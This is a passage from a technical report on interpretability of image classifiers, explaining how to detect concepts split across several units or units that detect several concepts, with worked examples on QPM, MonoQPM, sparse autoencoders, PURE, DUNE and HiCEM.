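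QPM isn't a clear case of this kind. If its 50 units detect 2.58 concepts each, the layer holds about 129 concepts in 50 dimensions. Two concepts that occupy the same unit have the same direction, so they overlap completely. A decoder that reads all 50 units could probably still separate them. For example, if the other units indicate a car, a unit that detects both birds and cars has presumably fired for the car. MonoQPM relies on similar information when it uses the highest-scoring class to decide which concept is present. QPM may well have superposition in its final units by the survey's definition, although nobody has measured how accurately a decoder could recover the concepts. The claim in *MonoQPM* is more plausible under the narrower definition, in which no single unit carries a concept.

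Either way, the head restricts only the final units. In the earlier layers of ResNet-50, each channel can still feed into many others. If a bird pattern and a car pattern overlap there, a final unit that responds to one will also respond somewhat to the other. Superposition in earlier layers could therefore cause some of the polysemanticity in the final units. It probably doesn't explain why a unit fires strongly for both the birds and the cars on its list, since training encourages that directly.

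### Splitting and merging in the same model

The glm-saga head for CUB-2011 has 809 units, and the average unit serves only 1.2 species, which leaves plenty of room for feature splitting. QPM has 20 species per unit, which leaves much less room for splitting but encourages the model to merge several concepts into one unit.

A model can still split one concept across several units while another unit detects several concepts. Suppose a QPM has two white-head units and one unit that detects both red eyes and headlights. Using one of the white-head units for headlights instead would solve both problems. But QPM fixes which units are assigned to which classes before retraining, so a unit assigned to gulls can't later switch to cars, even if it turns out to duplicate another.

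One class in *QPM*'s ImageNet model may involve both a concept split across units and a unit that detects several concepts. The model recognises the Black and Tan Coonhound partly through three units: one for heads like a Rottweiler's, one for heads like a Doberman's, and a neck unit that it also uses for pandas or bears. The two head units may divide a single concept, "head of a black-and-tan dog", but the model also uses them to tell Rottweilers from Dobermans, which is a reason to count them as two concepts. The neck unit may detect one kind of dark fur on all these animals, or a different pattern on each.

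## How can one measure that several units share one concept?

No single measure detects all three forms of feature splitting, which here means that several units represent one concept. The units can be duplicates that fire on the same images, represent sub-cases that occur in separate images, or form a continuum with overlapping ranges.

The examples below use 1,000 images and treat each unit as either firing or silent. This requires a threshold, because a real unit's average over its feature map is seldom exactly zero, and the results are worth checking with more than one threshold.

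### Units that fire together

Suppose unit A fires on 100 images and unit B on 95, and 90 of these images are the same. The *Jaccard overlap* is the number of images on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}} = \frac{90}{105} = 0.86 .$$

With $N$ images in total, the correlation between the two units is

$$r = \frac{N n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (N-n_A)\, n_B (N-n_B)}} = \frac{90{,}000 - 9{,}500}{\sqrt{90{,}000 \times 85{,}975}} \approx 0.92 .$$

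Two unrelated units of this size would share only 9.5 images on average, so A and B are good candidates for duplicates. Correlation also works on the raw activations, without a threshold.

Some papers use cosine similarity instead, which doesn't subtract each unit's mean. This can be badly misleading if units have a resting level above zero. For example, two units that rest at 0.5 and rise to 1 on 50 images each, with no images in common, have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

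Now suppose a concept appears in 100 images, and unit C fires on half of them and unit D on the other half. Their Jaccard overlap is 0 and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{0 - 50 \times 50}{50 \times 950} \approx -0.05 .$$

Most unrelated pairs also have a correlation near zero, so neither measure would draw attention to C and D.

### Similar meaning, separate images

The lack of overlap between C and D is weak evidence on its own. Two unrelated units that each fire on 50 of the 1,000 images have about a 7% chance of never firing together. A model with 50 such units has 1,225 pairs, and almost 90 of them would have no overlap by chance. To identify sub-cases, we also need evidence that the two units detect similar things.

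For latents in a sparse autoencoder, that evidence can come from their directions. The test is to find pairs with a high cosine between their directions and a Jaccard overlap near zero. In the earlier example of spread wings, the two latents were 40 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.77. Jin and colleagues also use direction to find redundant latents, because distinct concepts tend to have nearly perpendicular directions when there are many dimensions.

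The test has to check both whether the latents have similar directions and whether they fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together.

A classifier's units don't have directions that we can compare in this way. Each unit is its own axis of the layer, so any two are perpendicular, even if they are exact copies. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, offer a substitute. For each unit, their method collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops each one to the relevant region. A general-purpose vision model such as CLIP or DINOv2 turns every crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $\vartheta_j$,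 represents unit $j$. On ImageNet, 30 images per unit were enough to give a stable average. The similarity of two units and the redundancy of a set of $n$ units are

$$\text{sim}(j,k) = \frac{\vartheta_j \cdot \vartheta_k}{\lVert\vartheta_j\rVert\,\lVert\vartheta_k\rVert}, \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_{k \neq j}\, \text{sim}(j,k) .$$

C and D could score highly here even though they share no images, because the vision model may place wings seen from above close to wings seen from below.

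The redundancy score is better for comparing models than for finding splits. Suppose each of 50 units has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest neighbour. If the units within two pairs became exact copies of each other, the score would rise only from 0.40 to 0.45. The copies are easier to find by looking at the individual similarities.

Dreyer and colleagues checked their similarity measure against human judgement. Participants saw three groups of ten crops, where two of the groups came from the same unit, and had to pick out the other group. They were right 85.6% of the time, while a rule that paired the two most similar vectors was right more than 97% of the time. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to hurry, so more careful people might do better.

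The study supports using the score to measure how alike two units look, but the classifier may still treat them differently. Dreyer and colleagues note that zebra and boarfish stripes look alike but could play very different roles in a model that distinguishes the two animals. The score can also understate a shared concept when a unit is polysemantic, because the average mixes the unit's concepts. If half of a unit's crops show wings and half show cars, and the wing and car vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the unit's similarity to a pure wing unit is 0.71 instead of 1.

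Their results on redundancy mostly fit the earlier explanations. Larger and wider networks were more redundant, and dropout increased redundancy in a VGG-13 network but hardly affected two ResNets. An L1 penalty on activations usually reduced redundancy, which is a little surprising because such a penalty does not directly favor one unit over two copies. However, the units also became more specific, which may have made them look less alike.

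### Overlap that fades with distance

There seems to be no standard test for a continuum, but the overlaps between units should follow a recognisable pattern. Suppose 140 images, numbered in order, show a gull's head turning gradually from left to right. Five units each fire on 60 consecutive images, starting at images 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81.

| Distance between units | Shared images | Jaccard overlap | Correlation |
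|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Two steps apart | 20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Three or four steps apart | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

The test is whether some order of the units makes the overlap fall steadily with distance:

$$J_{i,i+1} > J_{i,i+2} > J_{i,i+3} \geq \dots$$

If the property is cyclic, such as the orientation of a curve, the last unit should also overlap with the first.

A search for pairs with a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 would find nothing here. A cut-off of 0.4 would connect each unit to its neighbours and so link all five, including the two at the ends that never fire together. But the same procedure can link three distinct concepts, such as white heads, webbed feet and water, because white heads often appear with webbed feet, and webbed feet with water. It helps to use images in which only the suspected property changes, as Gorton did with artificial curves. If the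 units share one concept, each unit's response should rise and fall as the property changes, with the peaks in the same order as the units.

Jaccard overlap is a poor measure when one unit fires only on images where another also fires. If a narrow unit fires on 50 of a broad unit's 100 images and nowhere else, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.5. *Activation coverage* instead divides the number of shared images by the number on which the narrow unit fires, which gives 1.0 here.

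Coverage also produces false alarms. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from language models. One latent had no interpretable meaning but fired on 20% of the words in the test text, so it completely covered most of the narrower latents. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it appeared to include a latent for political words.

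To filter out such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise when the narrow latent fires and use its weights as the true direction of the narrow concept, $d^*$. If $d_n$ and $d_b$ are the directions of the narrow and broad latents, the score is

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_n,\; d^* \cdot d_b) .$$

A pair of latents gets a high score only if both point towards the concept. The latent for time words scored much lower with the political latent than with latents for specific kinds of time expression.

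### The probe test

If people have labelled the images that show a concept, we can ask how many units it takes to recognise it. Chanin and colleagues did this for the first letters of words. They fitted a linear classifier, or *probe*, to all the latents with an L1 penalty, picked the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on only those. They repeated this with $k$ from 1 to 15 and measured F1 on held-out words. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of detections that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that the probe detects):

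$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

The probe test counts a concept as split if adding one more unit raises F1 by more than 0.03. For units C and D, the best single unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Using both units raises F1 by 0.33, to 1.0. This is far above the threshold, so the test detects the split that correlation missed.

However, this test can miss duplicates because it counts a split only when adding a unit raises F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose the concept appears in the 105 images on which A or B fires. A alone has an F1 of 0.976, so adding B raises it by only 0.024. The test can also miss small fragments. If a group of units covers all but 6 of a concept's 100 images, adding a unit that covers those 6 raises F1 by about 0.031. If the group misses only 5, the rise is 0.026, which is too small to count. Chanin and colleagues chose 0.03 after looking at cases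 such as the upper-case and lower-case latents for L, where splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Another task might need a different threshold.

F1 can also rise for reasons other than sub-cases. Two noisy copies of a unit can do better than one because their errors average out. Units for different concepts can also help. If the label is "gull", a unit for webbed feet may improve a probe that already uses a unit for white heads, so the label should describe the suspected concept as narrowly as possible. For birds, the human-labelled attributes in CUB-2011 could serve as labels, but a texture that nobody has named can't be tested this way.

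The result also depends on how the test combines units. Zhang and colleagues use F1 to compare concepts with latents, including on DINOv3 descriptions of images from ten ImageNet classes, but they count a concept as present only when all the chosen latents fire. This rule can identify a specific concept from several broad latents. It would give C and D an F1 of 0, because they never fire together.

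### Matching units across two models

A split is easier to recognise if another model represents the same concept with a single unit. Suvorikova and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that compares two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. It uses *optimal transport*, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

Each latent has an *energy*, the mean of its squared activation, which the method expresses as a share of its dictionary's total. Let $a_j$ be the share of latent $j$ in one dictionary and $b_k$ the share of latent $k$ in the other. Moving energy between them costs less if they fire alike:

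$$c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk}), \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(h_j h_k)}{\sqrt{e_j e_k}} ,$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations, $e_j$ and $e_k$ are the energies, and the mean runs over all inputs. The method then finds the plan $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b), \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k .$$

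The second term, weighted by $\varepsilon$, spreads the plan out slightly, which makes it unique and easy to compute. The fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

Suppose one dictionary has a latent for the whole 100-image concept and the other has two latents that behave like C and D, all with the same strength. If we consider only these three latents, the plan sends half of the broad latent's energy to each of the two narrower ones. Its similarity $\rho$ to each is $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. A method that looked only for the best match would miss one of the two.

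The fractions alone don't prove a split, because the plan has to send all the energy somewhere, even if there is no good match. The costs must also be low, which becomes harder to recognise as the number of pieces grows. With ten equal pieces, $\rho$ is only 0.32 for each. If both dictionaries divide the concept in the same way, every piece has an exact counterpart, so the plan shows no split.

In a small language model, two latents from different dictionaries both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the energy that the second received. The first latent could be a fragment of the second, or it could fire on the same words but more weakly. The percentages imply that it has only about 55% as much energy as the second, so it had almost no more to send. A latent that fires on exactly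 the same words at about three quarters of the strength would have the same share of energy, if the dictionaries' totals were equal.

Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method on four language models and no image models, but calculating $\rho$ requires only the activations of both sets of units on the same inputs. One could compare two QPMs trained from different random starts, or one with 25 units and one with 50, after setting the units' resting levels to zero. The choice of images would affect the result. In the smallest language model, the average matching cost for the same dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals.

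### Removing one unit, then the group

The measures so far describe when units fire or what they seem to detect. Setting units to zero shows how the classifier uses them. In a QPM this is simple, because setting a unit to zero lowers the score of every class that uses it by exactly the unit's activation.

Suppose all four units fire at a strength of 3, and the class uses both units of each pair. The table gives the average score lost over the images that show the concept. We count an image as showing the concept if at least one of the pair's two units fires on it.

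| Pair | Loss, one unit removed | Loss, both removed | Images on which the other unit still fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (remove A first) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 95 of 105 |
| C and D (remove C first) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 50 of 100 |

Removing only A leaves evidence for the concept in 90% of its images, and removing only C leaves half of the images unaffected. As in the earlier gull example, removing a single unit understates how much the class depends on the concept.

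But the loss from removing a group of units doesn't show that they share a concept. The classification head only adds up the units' contributions, so removing any two units subtracts the sum of theirs. Suppose a gull scores 15 and its closest rival, which uses neither white-head unit, scores 10. Removing one white-head unit leaves the gull ahead with 12, while removing both leaves it behind with 9. Removing a white-head unit and a webbed-feet unit with the same activations would have the same effect. One should therefore compare the loss with that from removing other groups of equal activation, and with the loss on images that don't show the concept, where it should be small.

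One should also measure the change relative to competing classes. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the average score of the wrong answers from the score of the right one. In a QPM, the closest competing class may be more informative than the average, because it often shares units with the correct class. Removing a shared unit lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

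Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that compares the changes in output when each latent is removed. Applying their formula to a linear head gives

$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk} \cdot \cos(W_j, W_k) ,$$

where $W_j$ lists the weights of unit $j$ for all classes. If two white-head units have $\rho = 0.92$ and serve 20 species each, but only five of the same ones, their causal similarity is $0.92 \times 0.25 = 0.23$. Near-duplicates can thus have quite different effects because the head assigns them to different classes. For C and D the value is 0 whatever classes they serve, so this measure can't detect sub-cases either.

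Group removal is most useful for checking whether the group is complete. If the group contains every unit for a concept, then after its removal, changing the concept in the picture should no longer affect the scores. Dreyer and colleagues tried something similar with a skin cancer detection network that relied on rulers, plasters and reddish skin. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the last layer before the output, choosing those that seemed to detect such artefacts. The network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. A red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Other units, not labelled as artefact detectors, must have carried some of the same information.

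### When two concepts always appear together

The numbers for A and B could also come from two different concepts. Suppose A detects white heads and B detects webbed feet. Both are visible in 90 photographs of gulls, only the head is visible in 10 because the feet are under water, and only the feet are visible in 5 because the head is outside the frame. The Jaccard overlap would still be 0.86 and the correlation 0.92.

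The 15 images on which the units disagree can help show whether A and B share a concept. If A fires without B mainly on swimming gulls, the units probably detect different things. If the disagreements follow no pattern and mostly involve activations close to the threshold, the units are more likely to be noisy duplicates.

If heads and feet appeared together in every image, a head detector (unit A) and a foot detector (unit B) would fire on the same images, and no calculation based only on when they fire could distinguish them from duplicates. One would have to change the images, for example by covering the head. This should stop both units from firing if they are duplicates, but only A if B detects feet. The covered area should be small and the patch plain, because an unusual image can change activations for other reasons.

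A search for units that split a concept into sub-cases can also produce false alarms, when two units look alike and never fire together but detect concepts that the model needs to keep apart. QPM's units for Rottweiler-like and Doberman-like heads may be such a pair. To test this, one can replace the two units with their sum in every class that uses either. If accuracy falls, the model was using the distinction; otherwise, the two units are more likely to share one concept.

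### An order of tests for 50 units

With a trained model that has 50 units, it makes sense to start with tests that need only one pass over the images:

1. Record all activations on images that were not used for training, and calculate the correlation and Jaccard overlap for all 1,225 pairs. For the highest pairs, look at the images on which the units disagree.
2. Find each unit's closest neighbours with SemanticLens. Pairs that look alike but rarely fire together are candidates for sub-cases.
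3. Arrange units with moderate overlap into chains, and check whether a visual property changes gradually along each chain.
4. If labels exist for a suspected concept, run the probe test on them.
5. Cover or edit the concept in a few dozen pictures, and see which of the suspected units respond.
6. Remove one unit and then the whole group, and compare the effect with that of random groups of equal activation.

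Optimal transport can wait until the end, because it requires a second trained model.

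## How is a unit that detects several concepts divided?

In this report, "feature splitting" means that one concept is spread over several units, though many papers use the term for dividing a polysemantic unit, which is one that detects several concepts. A polysemantic unit's activation alone doesn't show which concept caused it, so most methods for dividing the unit use earlier layers, where different patterns activate different channels.

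MonoQPM divides the units of a QPM one at a time, without changing the backbone's weights. The example below uses the earlier unit that detects white heads and streaked backs, which is used for ten gull species and ten sparrow species.

### Describing the images

Norrenbrock and colleagues start with the training images from the unit's 20 classes that the QPM classifies correctly. This leaves out mislabelled images that the model never learned. It also leaves out the other 180 species, so the method can't find a pattern that makes the unit fire only on those species.

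They then record what fraction of each earlier channel is active. If channel $i$ has a feature map $A_i$ with $P$ positions, the fraction is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}\left[A_{i,p} > 0\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a positive value and 0 otherwise. A map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives 0.25, and a map with 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives 1, although both have the same average.

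The idea comes from spline theory, which treats a ReLU network as many linear functions joined together. The set of ReLUs that are on determines which linear function the network applies to a picture. If the network processes white heads and streaked backs differently, pictures of each should switch on different sets. The fractions summarize those sets only roughly, since they don't record where in the map a channel was active. Average activations worked about as well as the fractions in tests.

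The next choice is how many layers to include. The last layers mostly reflect the class the network is about to predict, and including the final 30% of the network led to more concepts and worse results. To pick a depth for each unit, Norrenbrock and colleagues use the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent directions the data really use:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} .$$

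The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the data spread along each direction. Four equal values give a ratio of 4, while the values 4, 2, 1 and 1 give $64/22 \approx 2.9$ because the first direction dominates. The method calculates this ratio at every layer, finds the layer where it peaks, and chooses the layer with the highest ratio before that peak. The description of an image combines the fractions from all layers up to the chosen one. Norrenbrock and colleagues call this rule a heuristic.

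### Down to one dimension

The description now has thousands of numbers per image, but CUB-2011 has only about 30 training images per species, or 600 for this unit. When there are more numbers than images, some direction nearly always separates the classes, even if the labels are random. The method therefore applies principal component analysis first and keeps as many components as the participation ratio, rounded down, so a ratio of 2.9 would leave two.

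It then uses *linear discriminant analysis*, which looks for the direction $v$ along which classes differ most compared with the variation inside each class:

$$\max_v \; \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v} .$$

$S_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and $S_W$ describes the spread of images around their own class average. Suppose gull species average −2 along one direction and sparrow species average +2, and individual images vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is then $4/0.25 = 16$. A direction that mainly reflects the lighting would vary a lot within each species but very little between species, so its ratio would be close to zero.

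MonoQPM only needs to find groups of classes, so it keeps only the best direction and reduces each image to one number. Fisherfaces, a face-recognition method from 1997, combines the same two steps but would keep 19 directions for 20 classes, because it has to distinguish every class from the others.

Clustering along a single direction is fast and easy to plot, but it can hide a concept. If three groups of images form a triangle, two of them may overlap when projected onto the line. Norrenbrock and colleagues used one direction because keeping more produced many more concepts and raised the classification loss. They leave open whether some units need more than one.

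### Counting the concepts

The method now has to decide how many groups the 600 numbers form. It fits *Gaussian mixtures*, which describe the data as a sum of $m$ bell curves, each with its own mean, variance and share of the images. More curves always fit at least as well, so the method needs a penalty for adding them. The Bayesian Information Criterion provides one:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(m) = (3m-1)\ln n - 2\ln \hat L(m) ,$$

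where $n$ is the number of images and $\hat L(m)$ is the highest likelihood that $m$ curves can reach. The number of parameters is $3m-1$ because there are $m$ means, $m$ variances and $m-1$ free shares (the last share follows from the others). The method chooses the $m$ with the lowest BIC.

For the gull-and-sparrow unit, $n = 600$ and $\ln 600 \approx 6.40$. A second curve adds three parameters, which increases the penalty by about 19.2. Since the formula doubles the log-likelihood, the second curve is justified if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 9.6. That is an average of 0.016 per image, so even a modest gap between gulls and sparrows would be enough.

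The fitting procedure can give different results depending on where it starts. In one dimension, however, one can calculate exactly which division into $m$ groups has the smallest spread within groups. MonoQPM starts from that division, so it gives the same result every time. This calculation takes too long on ImageNet, so the method uses ten random starts there instead.

By a common rule of thumb, a BIC difference of 10 is very strong evidence for the better model. When MonoQPM divides a unit, the difference is typically around 100. Norrenbrock and colleagues count this as further evidence of polysemanticity, but I think it supports only the conclusion that one bell curve doesn't fit the data.

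Suppose the 600 images were spread evenly along the line with no gaps, as they might be if the unit detected a head that turns gradually from left to right. Fitting two bell curves instead of one would still raise the log-likelihood by at least 41 and improve the BIC by more than 60. Dividing the unit would then cut one continuous concept into pieces, causing feature splitting.

The amount of data also affects how readily a unit is divided. An ImageNet unit serves 100 classes on average, which together have about 128,000 training images. If the model classified all of them correctly, a second curve would need to raise the log-likelihood by 17.6, or 0.00014 per image. That is less than a hundredth of the increase per image required for the bird unit, so much smaller departures from a bell curve would count as extra concepts. This could partly explain why MonoQPM finds almost five concepts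 per unit on ImageNet and fewer than three on the smaller datasets with the same backbone.

The whole procedure takes a little over two minutes for CUB-2011 and almost 12 hours for ImageNet, and it involves no further training.

### Assigning classes to concepts

Each image now has a probability of belonging to each bell curve. MonoQPM averages these probabilities over the images of a class and assigns the class to every concept for which the average reaches

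$$\tau = \frac{1}{2 \times \text{number of concepts}} .$$

With two concepts the threshold is 25%, and with five it is 10%. Every class has at least one concept, because its highest average is always at least twice the threshold. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the factor of two by experiment, and other values gave similar results.

One unit in the bird model detects both white seabirds and sparrows. The Glaucous-winged Gull belongs only to the seabird concept. The Parakeet Auklet, a small dark seabird with a white belly, averages 66% for the seabird concept and 34% for the sparrow concept, so it belongs to both. A split of 80% to 20% would have put it in only one. The averages don't show whether a third of the auklet photographs clearly belong with the sparrows or whether most of them lie somewhere between the two groups.

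### Which concept is in the picture?

When the model classifies a new image, MonoQPM doesn't use the bell curves. It infers the concept from the scores that the original QPM gives to the classes. As before, $T_j$ is the set of classes that unit $j$ serves, $T_{j,k}$ the part of that set assigned to concept $k$, and $y_c$ the score of class $c$. The activation of the new unit for concept $k$ is

$$f_{j,k} = \begin{cases} f_j & \text{if } \max_{c \in T_{j,k}} y_c = \max_{c \in T_j} y_c, \\ \mu_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

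where $\mu_j$ is the unit's resting level, its value when it detects nothing. In other words, the method finds the highest-scoring class on the unit's list. The concepts of that class keep the full activation, and the others drop to the resting level. The new score of a class is then

$$y'_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} \; \max_{k \,:\, c \in T_{j,k}} f_{j,k} ,$$

so each of its original units still contributes once, through whichever of the class's concepts is most active.

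Suppose the unit fires at 3.0 on a photograph of a gull and has a resting level of 0.2. The best gull class scores 15 and the best sparrow class scores 9. The rule keeps the white-head concept at 3.0 and lowers the streaked-back concept to 0.2, which removes the interference from this unit and reduces the sparrow class's score to 6.2.

The predicted class stays the same. If Western Gull has the highest score of all 200 classes, it also has the highest score on the list of each unit it uses. All its concepts therefore keep their full activation, and its score doesn't change. The other classes' scores stay the same or fall, as long as no unit is below its resting level.

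The rule has two drawbacks. If the highest-scoring class is the Parakeet Auklet, both of its unit's concepts stay on, so the explanation doesn't show which one is present and the unit's interference remains. And if the QPM mistakes a sparrow for a gull, the explanation includes a white head, because the rule is based on the model's answer. This would mislead someone using the explanation to find out why the model went wrong. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest using the internal activations to decide instead, but leave that for future work.

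### A simpler baseline

To see how much of this procedure is necessary, Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried a baseline that uses no images. Species that look alike tend to have similar lists of weights in the head of the original dense network, so the baseline groups each unit's classes by the distance between their lists.

It uses Ward's method, which starts with every class in its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. For groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ classes with average weight lists $m_A$ and $m_B$, the addition is

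$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2 .$$

Running the mergers backwards gives a sequence of possible divisions. To reach a target such as 100 concepts from 50 units, the baseline repeatedly makes the division that reduces the spread most, whichever unit it belongs to. Someone has to choose the target, because the method can't determine how many concepts a unit detects.

The baseline also can't assign a class to two concepts, as the Parakeet Auklet requires. It uses the same distance between a gull and a sparrow for every unit that serves both, so it can't distinguish a unit that detects a red eye in both birds from one that detects a different pattern in each. Even so, it reduced interference, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from grouping similar classes.

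### Grouping by what drives the unit

MonoQPM's description of an image covers the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the unit. Gulls often appear near water and sparrows among branches, and discriminant analysis uses whatever separates the classes. A unit that detects the same dark eye in both birds might therefore be divided because the backgrounds differ.

Measuring what activates the unit avoids this. In the invented example below, a unit adds up three channels of the previous layer, each with a weight of 1.

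| Channel in the previous layer | Contribution on a gull | Contribution on a car |
|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 3 | 0 |
| Chrome | 0 | 3 |
| Curved edge | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The unit has the same activation on both pictures, but the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. A channel for water could be very active on the gull picture without appearing in the table, because the unit takes no input from it.

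Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, used this approach to divide units of ResNets trained on ImageNet. They took the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly and calculated how much each channel $i$ of the layer below contributed to unit $k$:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i} ,$$

which is the channel's activation times the unit's sensitivity to it. They grouped these lists with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. For a new image, PURE calculates the contributions and finds the nearest centre. One unit turned out to combine mazes with hairy dogs. The method needs no labels and doesn't alter the network, so the new units are only "virtual", and the classifier's output stays the same.

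Contributions matched visual similarity better than activations did. For one unit that detected vegetation on the horizon, comparing activations made the pictures seem too different because some contained boats or aeroplanes. The test measured visual similarity with CLIP, so it assumes that CLIP's similarity scores roughly match people's judgements.

This result concerns clustering the activations of a unit's own layer and may not carry over to MonoQPM. Norrenbrock and colleagues tried replacing their activation codes with descriptions by DINOv3, which worked about as well when they first masked everything outside the unit's active area. Backgrounds therefore don't seem to degrade the codes much on average, though they still might for individual units.

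PURE's main weakness is that the user has to set the number of groups. Its main experiments used two groups, which would divide a unit even if it detected only one concept. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues) criticises earlier methods for relying on such manual choices. PURE can also miss a concept that activates the unit less strongly than the others, because it uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most.

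### Rewiring the network

Virtual units exist only in the analysis, so one can't switch them off to see how the network would behave without them. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, build real units. They look for a unit that matters to two classes, then average its contributions over the images of each class. They treat the unit as polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5. One ResNet-50 unit responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages had a similarity of 0.47.

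One method replaces a unit that detects two concepts with three new units. Two of them each serve one class, and each drops the connections to channels that mainly serve the other class. Both keep the shared connections, so the third unit contains only those connections, and the network subtracts it to avoid counting them twice. On images of a given class, the unit for that class averaged 114% or 125% of the original unit's activation, depending on the class, and the other class's unit averaged −9% or −21%. The division doesn't change the network's output, but the method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

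*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these restrictions. An earlier version of the work called the method ELUDe. DUNE collects the places where a unit fires most strongly, which are single positions within images, not whole images. It scales each list of contributions to length 1, so that only the pattern matters, and then groups the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, leaves out unclear cases and determines the number of clusters itself.

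DUNE then divides the unit's weights. If a channel contributes clearly more to one cluster, or to a few of them, the new units for those clusters share its weight equally. Otherwise, all the new units share it. The new units' weights always add up to the original ones, so no third unit is necessary. The table shows both methods on the invented unit.

| Unit | White plumage | Chrome | Curved edge | On the gull | On the car |
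|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hesse and colleagues, bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hesse and colleagues, car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hesse and colleagues, subtracted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DUNE, bird | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| DUNE, car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

On DINOv2, DUNE matched the original accuracy of 84.3%, while the sparse autoencoders in the comparison lost between almost nothing and about 7 percentage points. The autoencoders that lost the least accuracy did not have the most coherent latents. DUNE's new units can have negative activations, and most are slightly active on most images, which makes them harder to interpret than a sparse autoencoder's latents. DUNE also divides each unit separately, so if two units both detect white heads along with something else, it produces two white-head units. Bağcı and colleagues note that removing such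 duplicates would sacrifice the exact match with the original network.

In a QPM, an exact match also preserves the interference. If a sparrow class adds up all the new units that replaced its old one, it gets the same undeserved score from a gull as before. To remove the interference, each class would have to use only the new units that belong to it, which would change the scores. MonoQPM allows this change and preserves only the top prediction. In the table, a gull class that used only DUNE's bird unit would still gain 0.5 from a car.

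### Dividing a labelled concept

Some interpretable classifiers learn their concepts from human labels. A *concept embedding model* represents each labelled concept, such as "contains vegetables", as a vector rather than a single number, and it predicts the class from all the vectors. The vector can contain more detail than the label, for example whether the vegetables are onions or carrots.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) divides a concept into sub-concepts with a method called Concept Splitting. The method collects the vectors for all images in which the model finds the concept and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. Each latent becomes a sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its positive examples. A second autoencoder does the same for images without the concept. An image can activate several latents, so a picture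 of onions and carrots can get both labels.

A new classifier, HiCEM, is then trained on the original labels and the new ones. The method needs labels for the broad concepts but none for the sub-concepts. Because the classifier is new, its output can differ from the original's. Accuracy fell from 76% to 74% on CUB-2011 and from 79% to 78% on ImageNet.

In one study, 20 participants accepted the name of an ImageNet sub-concept as an example of its parent concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of answers, compared with 0.9% for random images. A vision-language model had chosen the names, so some disagreement may come from poor names rather than poor sub-concepts.

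Despite the similar name, this differs slightly from dividing a polysemantic unit, because onions and carrots are sub-cases of one concept. On its own, the procedure would be deliberate feature splitting, but HiCEM keeps the broad concept as a parent. It estimates the parent's probability partly from the most likely sub-concept, assuming that vegetables are present only if one of the known kinds is. If the autoencoder had found only onions and carrots, HiCEM could therefore underestimate the probability of vegetables in a picture of leeks.

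Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) changed this estimate in *Digging Deeper* so that it no longer depends on the sub-concepts. They also added another level, such as "red apple" below "apple", with an autoencoder in which a specific latent can be active only when its parent is. Chanin and colleagues had suggested such rules as a remedy for absorption. Hill and colleagues tested how well the discovered concepts match human labels, which doesn't show whether the general latents still miss cases.

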